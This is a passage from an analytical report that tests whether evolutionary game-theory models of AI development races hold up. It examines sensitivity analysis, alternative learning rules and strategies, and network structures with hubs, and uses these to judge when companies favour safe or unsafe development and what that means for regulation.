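The most intuitive method is to change one parameter at a time. The modeller starts from the usual values, raises and lowers the speed advantage, puts it back, then does the same with the disaster probability and each of the other parameters. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses a cube to show what this misses. Each side of the cube is the range of one parameter. Someone who starts at the centre and moves along one direction at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the points they visit lie inside a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten parameters,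 the corresponding sphere fills only a quarter of one percent of the space, and with the seven that determine earnings in the basic race model, it fills less than 4%.

The effect of one parameter can depend on the value of another. In a short race, developers who are all unsafe earn (1 − p_r)s times as much as developers who are all safe, where p_r is the disaster probability and s is the speed advantage. Raising s from 1 to 3 increases this multiple by 2 if disasters never happen, but by only 0.2 if the disaster probability is 90%. A modeller who tests the speed advantage at just one disaster probability therefore gets an answer that is wrong for every other probability.

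A global sensitivity analysis changes all the parameters together and then works out how much each contributes. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of a parameter x is

S = V(E(Y | x)) / V(Y),

where V(Y) is the variance of the model's output when everything varies, and E(Y | x) is the average output when x has a particular value. Saltelli and colleagues describe the index as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of x. The total-effect index, which *SSRCA* (2025), a paper on sensitivity analysis for agent-based models, uses, also includes the interactions between x and the other parameters.

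The short race is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the speed advantage s is between 1 and 3, the disaster probability p_r is between 0 and 1, all values in each range are equally likely, and the output is (1 − p_r)s. The first-order Sobol index is then 75% for the disaster probability and 19% for the speed advantage, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 6%. On these assumptions, a regulator should investigate the disaster probability first. But if everyone agreed that the disaster probability was below 10%, the speed advantage would account for 99% of the variance. Sobol indices depend on both the model and someone's uncertainty about its parameters, so people who disagree about the plausible ranges will also disagree about what to measure.

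Computing time is no obstacle. According to *SSRCA*, the standard sampling scheme needs N(Q + 2) combinations of parameter values, where Q is the number of parameters and N is usually a power of two. With N = 1,024 and seven parameters, that is 9,216 combinations, and the two-company race model only requires evaluating some formulas for each one. Modellers in other fields face much heavier computation. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) mentions a COVID-19 model with 14 parameters, where a global analysis of only two to four parameters took more than 10,000 simulations.

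Common practice falls well short of this standard. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity or uncertainty analysis from 19 fields. They found that 34% changed one parameter at a time and 41% used a global method, while the rest had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Only about 7% of the papers had a clearly linear model, the only case where changing one parameter at a time is enough. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) reports an earlier estimate by Saltelli that 96% of sensitivity analyses in scientific journals are erroneous. The later review is probably more informative about influential work, since the reviewers actually read the papers.

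Agent-based modellers often neglect sensitivity analysis too. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, cite a survey of two journals in which at least three quarters of the papers from 2009 and 2010 had no serious sensitivity analysis. Another survey found a systematic one in 4% of papers on models of food supply chains. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend varying a simulation's rules as well as its numbers. When they did this with a well-known model of decisions in organizations, a rule had more influence on the results than any of the numbers.

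### What the race papers vary

The race papers are somewhat better than the worst of this practice. Han and colleagues vary two parameters together and show the frequency of unsafe development as a heat map. They vary the speed advantage and the disaster probability for short races, and mostly the chance of detection and the disaster probability for long ones. They keep the prize at 10,000, the cost of safety at 1 and, in races between two companies, the income at 4.

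Later work reused these values. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), which studies races on networks, lists every parameter value tried. It uses 17 speed advantages from 1 to 5, 21 disaster probabilities, 21 detection probabilities and two race lengths, but only one value each for the prize, the income, the cost of safety and the selection intensity.

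A heat map shows the interaction between its two axes, which changing one parameter at a time would miss. In a short race it also leaves out very little, because the algebra proves that the fixed values hardly matter as long as the loser gets nothing. In long races, however, the cost of safety relative to income sets the boundaries of the zone in which the advice is to encourage unsafe development, and every map has been drawn at one or two values of this relative cost. A global analysis would be most useful for long races, where the advice is also the most surprising part of the theory and the part most likely to do harm if it is wrong.

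### The zones depend on what one believes beforehand

Heat maps can also mislead because readers naturally judge a zone's importance by its area, which treats every value on the axes as equally likely. Two original calculations, using only the thresholds for short races, show how much this assumption matters.

If the speed advantage is uniform between 1 and 3 and the disaster probability is uniform between 0 and 1, the innovation zone's share is the average of 1 − 1/s over the range, which is 1 − ln(3)/2, or 45%. The compliance zone gets ln(3)/6, or 18%, and the dilemma zone gets the remaining 37%. If the axis for the speed advantage runs to 5, as it does in Cimpeanu and colleagues' maps, the shares become 60%, 13% and 27% because the axis is wider, not because anything about AI has changed.

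If the speed advantage is fixed at 1.5 and someone doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the disaster probability, a natural way to express their uncertainty is a log-uniform distribution from 0.001 to 1. This gives equal weight to the ranges from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10% and from 10% to 100%. The probability is then 84% for the innovation zone, 12% for the dilemma zone and 4% for the compliance zone. A regulator with these beliefs would conclude that leaving companies alone is nearly always right, while one with the first set of beliefs would think a dilemma quite likely.

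Neither distribution is based on data, and both are reasonable ways to express ignorance. Saltelli and colleagues quote a harsh definition of pseudo-science by the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, as work in which "uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate". This description would be unfair to the race papers, which report the whole range of disaster probabilities and make their advice conditional on the probability. It is fairer to the rule of thumb about sprints and marathons, which omits the disaster probability.

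### Harm to people outside the race

All these shares count only what developers earn. Han and colleagues tested what happens if a disaster spreads, but only to the other companies in the race. In their supplement, a safe company loses a fraction γ of its earnings when an unsafe rival has a disaster. This enlarges the innovation zone in long races, where copying sets the zone's boundary, because shared damage makes safe companies do worse against unsafe ones. In short races, the boundary comes from comparing an all-safe population with an all-unsafe one. Safe companies have no unsafe rivals in either population, so shared damage cannot move the boundary.

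Harm to outsiders does move the boundary in short races, as another original calculation shows. Measure everything in units of what a safe company earns per round, and suppose that a disaster costs outsiders d of these units. A safe company then contributes 1 to the welfare of society. An unsafe one contributes (1 − p_r)s in earnings and subtracts p_r × d in expected harm. Safety is jointly better when

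1 > (1 − p_r)s − p_r × d, which means p_r > (s − 1)/(s + d).

With a speed advantage of 1.5 and no harm to outsiders, this is the familiar threshold of 33%. If d is 10, the threshold falls to 4.3%, and if d is 100, to 0.5%. (If d instead compares the damage from one disaster with a safe company's earnings over the whole race, the thresholds are slightly lower, at 3.0% and 0.3%.) The upper threshold stays at 78%, because companies that copy one another's profits take no notice of damage to anyone else. All the territory that the innovation zone loses therefore goes to the dilemma zone, whose share grows under both sets of beliefs:

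| Share of the dilemma zone | d = 0 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed advantage uniform from 1 to 3, disaster probability uniform from 0 to 1 | 37% | 74% | 81% |
| Speed advantage 1.5, disaster probability log-uniform from 0.001 to 1 | 12% | 42% | 73% |

If d were 100, the two regulators who disagreed would both expect a dilemma. The survey's 5% is a flawed estimate of p_r, but using it in the model puts the race in the innovation zone if d is 0 and in the dilemma zone if d is 10.

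If the calculation includes harm to outsiders, it should also include any benefits they get from faster AI, such as earlier medicines. If successful development is worth ten times as much to outsiders as to the developers, and d is 10, the threshold rises back from 4.3% to 21%. The result depends on how the damage from a disaster compares with the benefits of arriving sooner, and people disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with game theory.

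Large harms also increase the evidence a regulator would need before it could safely leave a race alone. With no harm to outsiders, eight disaster-free races by unsafe companies would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the race is in the innovation zone. With d at 10, it would take about 70 such races, and with d at 100, about 600.

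## Do the results survive other learning rules and other strategies?

Even perfect measurements would not test the models' assumptions about how companies revise their strategies and which strategies they can choose from. Modellers can vary both assumptions without new data. Most examples here use the standard short race in a well-mixed population, with a speed advantage of 1.5.

### What the selection intensity means

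The basic race model's copying formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), is known as the Fermi rule. It multiplies β by a payoff gap, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs. In the short race, the prize is worth 100 points per round, and with β at 0.1, a gap of 100 points gives a copying probability of 99.995%. In the long race, companies earn only a point or two per round, and a gap of 1 point at the same β gives a probability of 52%. Fernández Domingos and Han set β to 2 in their main simulations, but they count earnings over a whole race instead of per round, so their value isn't directly comparable with 0.1.

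Small differences in copying add up over many decisions. In the worked example with a 60% disaster risk, the long-run odds of unsafe over safe development are e^(2020β) to 1 when companies rarely try strategies at random. This follows from a formula in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008). β would have to fall to about 0.0002 before the unsafe share dropped to 60%.

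### Which rules keep the threshold

Imitation under the Fermi rule favours safety when the disaster probability is above 78%. The table compares this threshold with those for other rules. All the thresholds except the first are original calculations.

| How companies revise their strategies | Disaster probability above which safety is favoured |
|---|---|
| Fermi rule | 78% |
| Proportional imitation: copy only a company that earns more, with a probability proportional to the gap | 78% |
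| Copying the best: adopt the strategy with the highest average earnings | 78% |
| Best response: adopt whatever would earn most against the current population | 78% |
| Birth–death reproduction: strategies spread in proportion to their earnings | 83% |
| Birth–death reproduction after a single race | over 99% |
| Fermi rule after a single race, counting disasters as they happen | 67% |

Antal and colleagues prove that the risk-dominance threshold holds for any selection intensity and mutation rate if two conditions are met. A player's payoff must be the sum of its payoffs against each opponent, and payoffs must affect switching only through the difference between the two strategies' payoffs. At the threshold, the advantage of safe companies when 70 out of 100 are safe then equals their disadvantage when 30 are safe, so the population spends as much time with a safe majority as with an unsafe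 one. The proof also gives the correction for small populations, which raises the threshold to 85% when there are five companies.

The second condition fails under birth–death reproduction, which depends on the ratio of payoffs. When nearly everyone is unsafe, a safe company earns almost nothing, so the ratio is enormous even if the difference is only a few points. If payoffs alone determine which strategies spread in a large population, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(4s) instead of 1 − 1/(3s). Antal and colleagues show that the original threshold returns if payoffs only slightly influence reproduction.

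The choice of rule matters only when the disaster probability is above 67%. Below that, unsafe development earns more against any rival, so every rule that responds to average earnings leads companies to develop unsafely. Above 67%, companies do best by matching their rivals, so a population can stay in either safe or unsafe development. At a disaster probability of 70%, a safe population of best responders stays safe unless more than about 18 in 100 companies try unsafe development at the same time. Under the Fermi rule, roughly one unsafe newcomer in a thousand would take over with β at 0.1, and practically none would with β at 1.

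Antal and colleagues warn that a population may therefore take a very long time to reach its long-run distribution. Although the forecast between 67% and 78% is unsafe development, an industry in that range that starts out safe could stay safe for longer than regulators need to plan for, and a temporary rule that made every company safe might have a lasting effect. Below 67%, companies would go back to unsafe development as soon as the rule ended.

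### Learning from one race or from many

All the rules in the first five rows use average earnings, as if companies had watched a great many races before changing strategy. *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) studies what happens when players revise their strategies after only a few games. In one example, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0.01 each, while a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0.25 and the defector earns 0.75. Cooperation earns more whatever the other player does, and it takes over if players have many games between revisions, but if only one pair plays before each revision, defection takes over from nearly any starting point.

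This happens because payoffs have no influence when two players with the same strategy meet, since that strategy spreads whichever of them reproduces. Payoffs matter only in mixed pairs, where the defector earns three times as much as the cooperator. Two or three games between revisions were enough to bring cooperation back in this example. In a matching game, the usual result needed about 100 games between revisions.

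In the short race, a safe company earns 0.6 points against an unsafe rival, while the rival averages 152.4 × (1 − p_r). Because this rule compares those two payoffs, unsafe development wins unless the disaster probability, p_r, is above 99.6%. But fast revision doesn't always favour the worse outcome. Roca and colleagues cite earlier work by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which players who revise after one game settle on the equilibrium that is better for everyone. They also cite a later study by Miękisz in which the result depends on the population size and the mutation rate.

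When disasters are possible, a company that looks at one rival's last race sees either a large prize or a ruined business, not the average of the two. Suppose that half of all companies are safe, and that a company almost always copies one that has earned clearly more. An unsafe company earns more than a safe one if it escapes disaster, which has probability 1 − p_r. The safe company earns more if the unsafe one has had a disaster and the safe company's own rival was also safe, which has probability p_r/2. The two probabilities are equal when p_r is 67%, whatever the speed advantage. Safety does better than under the usual rule because the size of an unsafe winner's prize no longer matters, only how often the unsafe company earns more.

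If companies compare themselves with the most successful company in the industry instead of a random one, the result is much worse for safety. When ten unsafe companies each face a 90% chance of disaster, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. The survivor earns more than any safe company, so everyone copies it. Executives may learn in a similar way, since business success stories seldom feature the companies that took the same risks and failed.

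### How people revise their strategies

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) measured a learning rule directly in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They had 400 biology students play 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, in groups of 16. After each round, the students saw what their four neighbours had chosen and earned. The main analysis covers 5,760 decisions by the 240 students who kept the same neighbours.

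At the beginning, 62% of decisions were consistent with copying the best-earning neighbour, or staying put if nobody had done better. Students switched more often when the payoff gap was larger, and the Fermi rule fitted best with β at 1.20 per euro. At the largest possible gap, €1.60, this gives a copying probability of 87%. In the race example, the largest gap in average earnings is 60 points, which gives 99.8% with β at 0.1. The race model's imitators therefore copy higher earners more reliably than the students did, and a β of about 0.03 would match the students better.

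The students also chose at random far more often than most models assume. Even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, they switched 25% to 28% of the time. Reproducing this in a model requires a mutation rate of about 0.5, because a random pick between two strategies lands on the player's current one half the time. With that mutation rate, the long-run share of unsafe development in the race example falls from almost 100% to about 68%, or to 58% if β is also set to match the students. Unsafe development is still the majority, as the proof by Antal and colleagues implies. Random choice became less common during the experiment, by about 4% per round, so experienced players may behave more like the model.

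Defectors were more reluctant to change than cooperators, which is harder to reconcile with that proof. At equal payoffs, the fitted curves give switching probabilities of 31% for defectors and 53% for cooperators, so switching depended on more than the payoff difference. If unsafe companies are similarly reluctant to change, safety spreads only if the probability of a disaster is above 78%.

It is also doubtful how much of this was imitation. In 1,400 of the decisions, a defector had four defecting neighbours, and three quarters of the time the defector kept defecting. These decisions count as imitation, although the students may have seen no reason to change. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a similar problem. More than 70% of its participants' actions matched copying the best, but with only two options many would match by chance. When the researchers simulated players who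 copied the best, cooperation either died out or became almost universal, and never settled at the level they had observed. Ten years later, *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) still found "little to no evidence" in earlier work that people imitate more successful opponents in such games. Lenaerts also co-authored the basic race model.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites experiments in which people often respond to what others do, regardless of what others earn. It favours models in which players learn from the results of their own past actions. The race models can partly allow for responses to others' behaviour, because a strategy may itself depend on what a rival does.

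### A rival that cheats once

The basic race model has one conditional strategy, Conditionally Safe (CS). Han and colleagues acknowledged that others were possible but left them out for simplicity. Fernández Domingos and Han added Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move, after many participants in their experiment had started unsafe.

Their race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The company that has advanced furthest at the end wins 100 points, and companies that are level share them. A safe round is worth one step and an unsafe round 1.5 steps. Only a winner, or a company that ties for first place, can have a disaster, with a probability proportional to its share of unsafe rounds. The two simplest strategies, Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU), earn these totals:

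| Average total for the race | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS earns | 59 | 5.4 |
| AU earns | 121.6 × (1 − p_r) | 68 × (1 − p_r) |

Two AS companies each get half the prize (50 points) and 1 point per round (9 points), for a total of 59. An AS company racing an AU company gets only 0.6 points per round, or 5.4 in total. The AU company gets the whole prize and 2.4 points per round, or 121.6 before accounting for disasters. Two AU companies each get half the prize and 2 points per round, or 68 before accounting for disasters.

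With only these two strategies, everyone developing safely is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − p_r), which means the disaster probability p_r must be at least 51.5%. Everyone developing unsafely is an equilibrium if p_r is at most 92.1%. Between these values both are equilibria, so a safe industry could remain safe.

When a CAS company races an AS company for nine rounds, the CAS company skips safety in the first round and earns 2.4 points. It then copies its rival's safe moves and earns 1 point in each of the other eight rounds. It finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. Because it was unsafe in only one of the nine rounds, its risk of disaster is 10% even when the maximum disaster probability is 90%. It therefore earns 99.4 points on average, compared with the 59 it would have earned by being safe throughout. It gains even more at lower disaster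 probabilities, so Always Safe is never an equilibrium at the three levels that Fernández Domingos and Han studied (10%, 60% and 90%).

At 10% and 60%, the equilibria consist of AU and CAS companies, which behave identically towards each other because both start and stay unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is CS. A CS company facing an AU rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it doesn't win the prize and has no risk of disaster. It earns 16.6 in nine rounds, while an AU company facing the same rival earns 6.8 because it shares a prize that will probably be lost in a disaster.

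The simulations give similar results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) lists predicted frequencies of unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% for the three risk levels. When Fernández Domingos and Han removed each strategy in turn, AS remained negligible in every version that included it. But adding the conditional strategies hardly changes companies' predicted behaviour. With AS and AU alone, imitation would favour safety above a disaster probability of 66%, and with all four strategies unsafe play drops sharply at about 60%.

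The important change is that companies in a CS population have a reason to stay safe, because a company that cuts corners can expect its rival to do the same in the next round. This deterrent works only if companies can see whether their rivals are cutting corners, which is a better argument for transparency than anything in the two-strategy model.

Two rules of the game strongly affect these results. The first is that any lead, however small, wins the whole prize. If a lead of half a step counted as a tie, the CAS company in the nine-round example would earn 56.4 at a disaster probability of 60%, less than the 59 it would earn by staying safe, and Always Safe would again be an equilibrium. The second is that losers are immune to disaster. If a CS company bore the risk of its own eight unsafe rounds, it would earn 3.3 instead of 16.6 against an AU rival at a disaster probability of 90%, and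 universal unsafe development would be a second equilibrium.

Another weakness of the basic race model is that its finishing line is fixed. In a 100-round race against an AS or CS rival, a company that is safe for 99 rounds and unsafe in the last wins the whole prize with a hundredth of the usual disaster risk, and the rival has no time to respond. The company earns about 99 points per round instead of 50, even when the disaster probability is 90%. Rivals would then gain by being unsafe one round earlier, and so on back towards the start. The compliance zone therefore depends on excluding companies that can count the rounds. The random ending used by Fernández Domingos and Han prevents this strategy, and so would any market in which a tiny lead earns only a slightly larger share.

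With more than two strategies, the results can also depend on the mutation rate, which is how often companies try strategies at random. Han and colleagues assumed a low rate, which made the computation easier. With two strategies, the rate can't affect which one is more common, but *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) shows that with three, raising it can reverse their order. In the short race with AS, AU and CS, a very high rate would lower the threshold for safety from 78% to about 73%, because two of the three strategies start safe. The result then depends directly on which strategies the modeller includes.

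### Would large companies imitate?

*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* calls imitation less plausible when a strategy that works for one player need not work for another, for instance because they face different opponents. That describes AI companies quite well. A start-up with little to lose may profit from a gamble that would be foolish for a company with a large existing business. The paper instead uses introspection, in which a player compares its own payoff with what another strategy would have earned it. In the race example with a 60% disaster risk and β at 0.1, introspection would make about 95% of companies unsafe, so replacing imitation with introspection makes little difference there.

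Large companies also employ people to think ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han partly answer this objection with an equilibrium analysis that involves no learning. It gives the same order as the imitation model, with AU and CAS at the two lower risk levels and CS at the highest. A company that worked out its best reply to each rival would have no reason to depart from these equilibria.

This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on imitation, at least at those three levels and with those four strategies. It is weaker evidence about what a few far-sighted companies would do, because they could invent other strategies, sign contracts or agree to share the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han list the small set of fixed strategies and the lack of more varied learning rules among the study's limitations.

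## Do the results survive other networks of competitors?

In a well-mixed population, any company may race and copy any other. Real companies have particular rivals. A firm that makes hospital software may have two, while a technology giant has rivals in dozens of markets. Modellers represent these differences with a network, in which linked companies race and can copy each other.

Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the basic race model on several networks and found much less unsafe development when a few companies had far more links than the rest. They concluded that this inequality in links reduces the need for regulation. But the effect depends on whether the model measures a company's success by its total earnings from all its races or by its average earnings per race, and nobody knows which measure AI companies use when they copy one another.

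### Lattices and hubs

The simulations compare four networks:

| Network | Companies | Links per company | Unsafe development in the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 100 | 99 | As the thresholds predict |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 | Almost the same |
| Barabási–Albert (BA) | 1,000 | 4 on average, many more for a few | Much less |
| Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin (DMS) | 1,000 | 4 on average, many more for a few | Less still |

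The last two are scale-free networks, in which most companies have few links and a few "hubs" have many. Both grow one company at a time. In a BA network, a newcomer is more likely to link to companies that already have many links. In a DMS network, it links to two companies that are already linked to each other, which creates many triangles of companies that all race one another.

Each company starts as Always Safe or Always Unsafe, at random. It races all its neighbours and adds up what it earns. Then one company compares its total with a random neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy under the Fermi rule, with β set to 1. Payoffs in a short race differ by tens of points, so at this β a company almost always copies a neighbour that has earned more. Cimpeanu and colleagues repeat the process for thousands of generations and record how many companies are unsafe at the end. They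 average the results over 25 runs on each of ten networks of each scale-free type.

On the lattice, slightly more companies are safe near the upper threshold, but nothing else changes. Giving each company eight neighbours instead of four makes no difference. Hubs make a large difference in part of the dilemma zone. With a speed advantage of 1.5, they help most towards the top of the zone, at disaster probabilities such as 65% and 78%. They do not help towards the bottom, where the paper says regulation is still necessary.

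In long races, hubs lead more companies to take risks when risk-taking raises their joint earnings, so governments would have less reason to encourage it. Hubs also lead some companies to take risks when everyone would be better off if companies acted safely.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some companies permanently safe, whatever they earned, starting with the hubs, which had the most links. In a short race with a disaster probability of 50%, this led many of the other companies to become safe. At 10%, where developers earn more by being unsafe, it reduced unsafe development more gradually. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make all 1,000 companies safe, even where the model favours risk-taking. The researchers see this as a way to regulate under uncertainty, because a government could focus on a few well-connected companies without first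 determining which zone the race is in.

### Why companies copy hubs

In the example with a 60% disaster risk, two safe companies earn 50 points each, two unsafe ones earn 30 each, and an unsafe company earns 60 against a safe rival, which gets nothing. A safe hub with 40 rivals, half of them safe, would earn 20 × 50 = 1,000 points. A small unsafe company with two safe rivals, one of them the hub, would earn only 120. The small company beats the hub in their race but then copies the hub's safe strategy because the hub has the higher total.

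As more neighbours copy the safe hub, its total rises towards 2,000. An unsafe hub of the same size starts with 1,800, but its total falls to 1,200 as its neighbours copy it. If the two hubs then compare totals, the unsafe one switches. Because each hub's neighbours copy it, comparing two hubs is close to comparing an all-safe population with an all-unsafe one, and the safe population does better throughout the dilemma zone.

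This probably also explains why hubs help so little at the bottom of the zone. At a disaster probability of 40%, an unsafe hub among imitators earns 45 points per link and a safe one earns 50, so an unsafe hub with 12% more links looks more successful than a safe one. At 65%, the unsafe hub earns 26 points per link and would need almost twice as many links as the safe hub to look more successful.

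The results also depend on which strategies companies start with. An unsafe hub with 40 unsafe neighbours still earns 1,200 points, while a small safe company with two links can earn at most 100. If every hub started out unsafe, safety would have almost no chance of spreading. Cimpeanu and colleagues assign strategies at random, so some of their hubs are safe at the start, but a government can't count on that.

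In their supplement, they also divide each company's total by its number of links. In the example, the safe hub with 1,000 points then averages 25 per race and the small unsafe company averages 60, so the hub now copies the small company. With this change, the scale-free networks give much the same results as the lattice and the well-mixed population. They do slightly better in the dilemma zone of short races, but in part of the long-race range where safety would be better, they produce more unsafe development than either of the other two.

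Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, had already found the same weakness in a prisoner's dilemma. His 5,000 players have eight neighbours on average and pay a fee h for every game. Before the fee, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns somewhat more than 1 against a cooperator, and everyone else earns nothing. When h is below 0.24, scale-free networks promote cooperation. At 0.6 they still do, but only if defecting against a cooperator earns no more than 1.1. At 1 the advantage disappears, because players with many links lose payoff by playing so often and copy players with few links.

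If every player has the same number of links, the fee makes no difference because it takes the same amount from each of them, so entry costs can be ignored in a well-mixed population. On a network with hubs, entry costs can decide the result. If each race in the example cost 30 points to enter, the safe hub's 1,000 points would become a loss of 200, while the small unsafe company would still make a profit of 60.

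### Totals or averages for AI companies?

Adding up earnings makes sense if each link is a separate market with its own prize. For example, a company that wins in search, translation and medical imaging earns three prizes.

However, the hubs in the simulations run all their races at full speed. A real company has to divide its engineers and computing power among its projects, or pay for more of both. Each additional race therefore has a cost of the kind that Masuda studied. In AI development this cost can be large compared with what a typical race earns, and the company with the most links then no longer has an advantage in total earnings.

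If the links instead join companies competing for a single prize, such as building the first AI that surpasses people at everything, adding up a company's payoffs against each rival makes no sense, because a company with four rivals cannot win the prize four times. Dividing the total by the number of rivals is at least more realistic.

Some costs do not grow with the number of links. For example, one safety team might serve all of a company's products. In a related cooperation game, *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compares players who make a separate contribution for each neighbour with players who split one fixed contribution among all their neighbours. Scale-free networks help cooperators in both cases, but far more when the contribution is split. This difference could matter in long races, where precautions are a major cost, but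 much less in short ones, where the main disadvantage of safety is lost time, which sharing a team does not reduce.

What companies copy also depends on what their managers look at. A manager deciding whether to skip safety tests would learn little from a very large company's total profit, which mostly reflects its size. The profit on a comparable product would be more informative, and it is closer to an average than to a total. Small companies may still imitate large ones because they are famous or because customers expect it. A regulator could check whether small developers adopt the biggest companies' safety practices more readily than those of smaller, equally profitable companies.

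Until someone has done this, it is safer to assume average earnings. A government that wrongly relied on the hub effect would leave companies unregulated in a race where regulation would have helped them. This uncertainty only partly weakens the case for targeting hubs. Making the largest developers safe reduces the risk from those developers either way, but the simulations in which others follow them use total earnings.

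### Measuring the effect of a network with one number

Mathematicians can sometimes work out the effect of a network without a simulation. Suppose strategy A earns a against itself and b against strategy B, while B earns c against A and d against itself. Tarnita and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, showed that A is the more common strategy in the long run if

σa + b > c + σd.

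The structure coefficient, σ, depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. It measures the extra weight given to a strategy's earnings against its own kind. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1 and the condition is ordinary risk dominance. The theorem requires weak selection, meaning that payoffs influence copying only slightly.

A ring of companies shows where σ comes from. Each company has two neighbours, and a block of safe companies borders a block of unsafe ones. Under the Fermi rule, the two companies at the border compare payoffs. Each has one safe neighbour and one unsafe neighbour, so the safe company earns a + b and the unsafe one earns c + d. The safe block grows if a + b > c + d, so σ is 1, as in a well-mixed population.

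Another common rule is death–birth updating. A company replaces its strategy with one of its neighbours' strategies, with a probability proportional to their earnings. Its own earnings don't count, so only those of its two neighbours matter. If the last safe company in a block revises its strategy, it chooses between a safe neighbour that earns 2a and an unsafe one that earns c + d. If the first unsafe company does so, it chooses between a safe neighbour that earns a + b and an unsafe one that earns 2d. Adding the two cases gives 3a + b > c + 3d, so σ is 3. This rule counts the earnings of companies inside a block, which race only companies with the same strategy.

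For large networks in which every company has k neighbours, *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) under death–birth updating. With four neighbours, σ is 5/3. But σ stays at 1 under the Fermi rule and under birth–death updating, in which successful companies spread their strategy to random neighbours.

Putting the payoffs of the short race into the condition gives a new upper threshold, which is an original calculation:

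p_r > 1 − σ / (s(σ + 2)).

When σ is 1, the threshold is the familiar 1 − 1/(3s). The table shows the threshold for a speed advantage of 1.5. The σ values for five companies come from a formula for small populations in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (2018).

| Network and update rule | σ | Copying favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| Large well-mixed population | 1 | 78% |
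| Four neighbours, Fermi rule or birth–death | 1 | 78% |
| Eight neighbours, death–birth | 1.29 | 74% |
| Four neighbours, death–birth | 1.67 | 70% |
| Large ring, death–birth | 3 | 60% |
| Five companies, all linked, death–birth | 0.6 | 85% |
| Five companies in a ring, death–birth | 1.4 | 73% |

The lower threshold stays at 33%, because it compares an all-safe population with an all-unsafe one, and who races whom doesn't affect that comparison. The dilemma zone therefore shrinks, but it would disappear only if σ were infinite. Even on a large ring with death–birth updating, it runs from 33% to 60%.

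The same lattice can give a threshold of 78% or 70%, depending on the update rule. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, find a similar contrast for cooperation in general. If all players have the same number of neighbours, weak selection never favours cooperation under birth–death updating, but it can under death–birth updating. Death–birth updating requires a company to ignore its own results when it changes strategy, which would be strange for a real company. If companies on the large ring count their own earnings along with their neighbours', σ falls from 3 to 5/3 and the threshold rises from 60% to 70%.

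There was no formula for scale-free networks when Nowak and colleagues wrote their review, but they do report an exact result for the star, the most extreme case of a hub. In a star, one company is linked to all the others, and the others have no links to each other. Under death–birth updating, σ is 1, so the threshold is 78% and the hub has no effect on it. The outer companies copy the hub however much it earns, because they have no other neighbour. The hub chooses among outer companies that have each run only one race, against the hub. The large totals that make hubs influential in the simulations therefore have no effect here.

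In *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, McAvoy and Wakeley (2020) have since developed a method that works for any fixed network. They also show that a single σ is not enough when players divide one contribution among their neighbours, because the payoff from an interaction then depends on how many neighbours each player has. On some networks, the mutation rate determines whether selection favours the social behaviour.

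The theorem cannot confirm the hub effect that Cimpeanu and colleagues found, because it assumes weak selection and their simulations used strong selection. The two approaches do agree on the lattice, where the Fermi rule gives σ = 1 and the simulated thresholds barely moved.

### People on networks

Roca and colleagues describe the "lack of generality" of evolutionary game models as the main conclusion of their review. Details of who interacts with whom and how players revise their strategies can change the result completely. Roca and colleagues advise modellers to represent each problem accurately until someone knows which details matter. For AI races, that would mean finding out how companies respond to their rivals before drawing conclusions from the shape of the network.

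Experiments with people give some idea of what such evidence could look like. The largest is by Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools and placed 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where the number of neighbours varied from 2 to 16. In every round, each student chose to cooperate or defect with all neighbours at once. With each neighbour, a student earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

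On both networks, the students' cooperation fell from about 60% to 40% within a few rounds and then slowly to about 30%, whereas simulated imitators should have cooperated far more on the network with hubs. Students with many neighbours cooperated about as often as those with few, although there were too few hubs to be sure.

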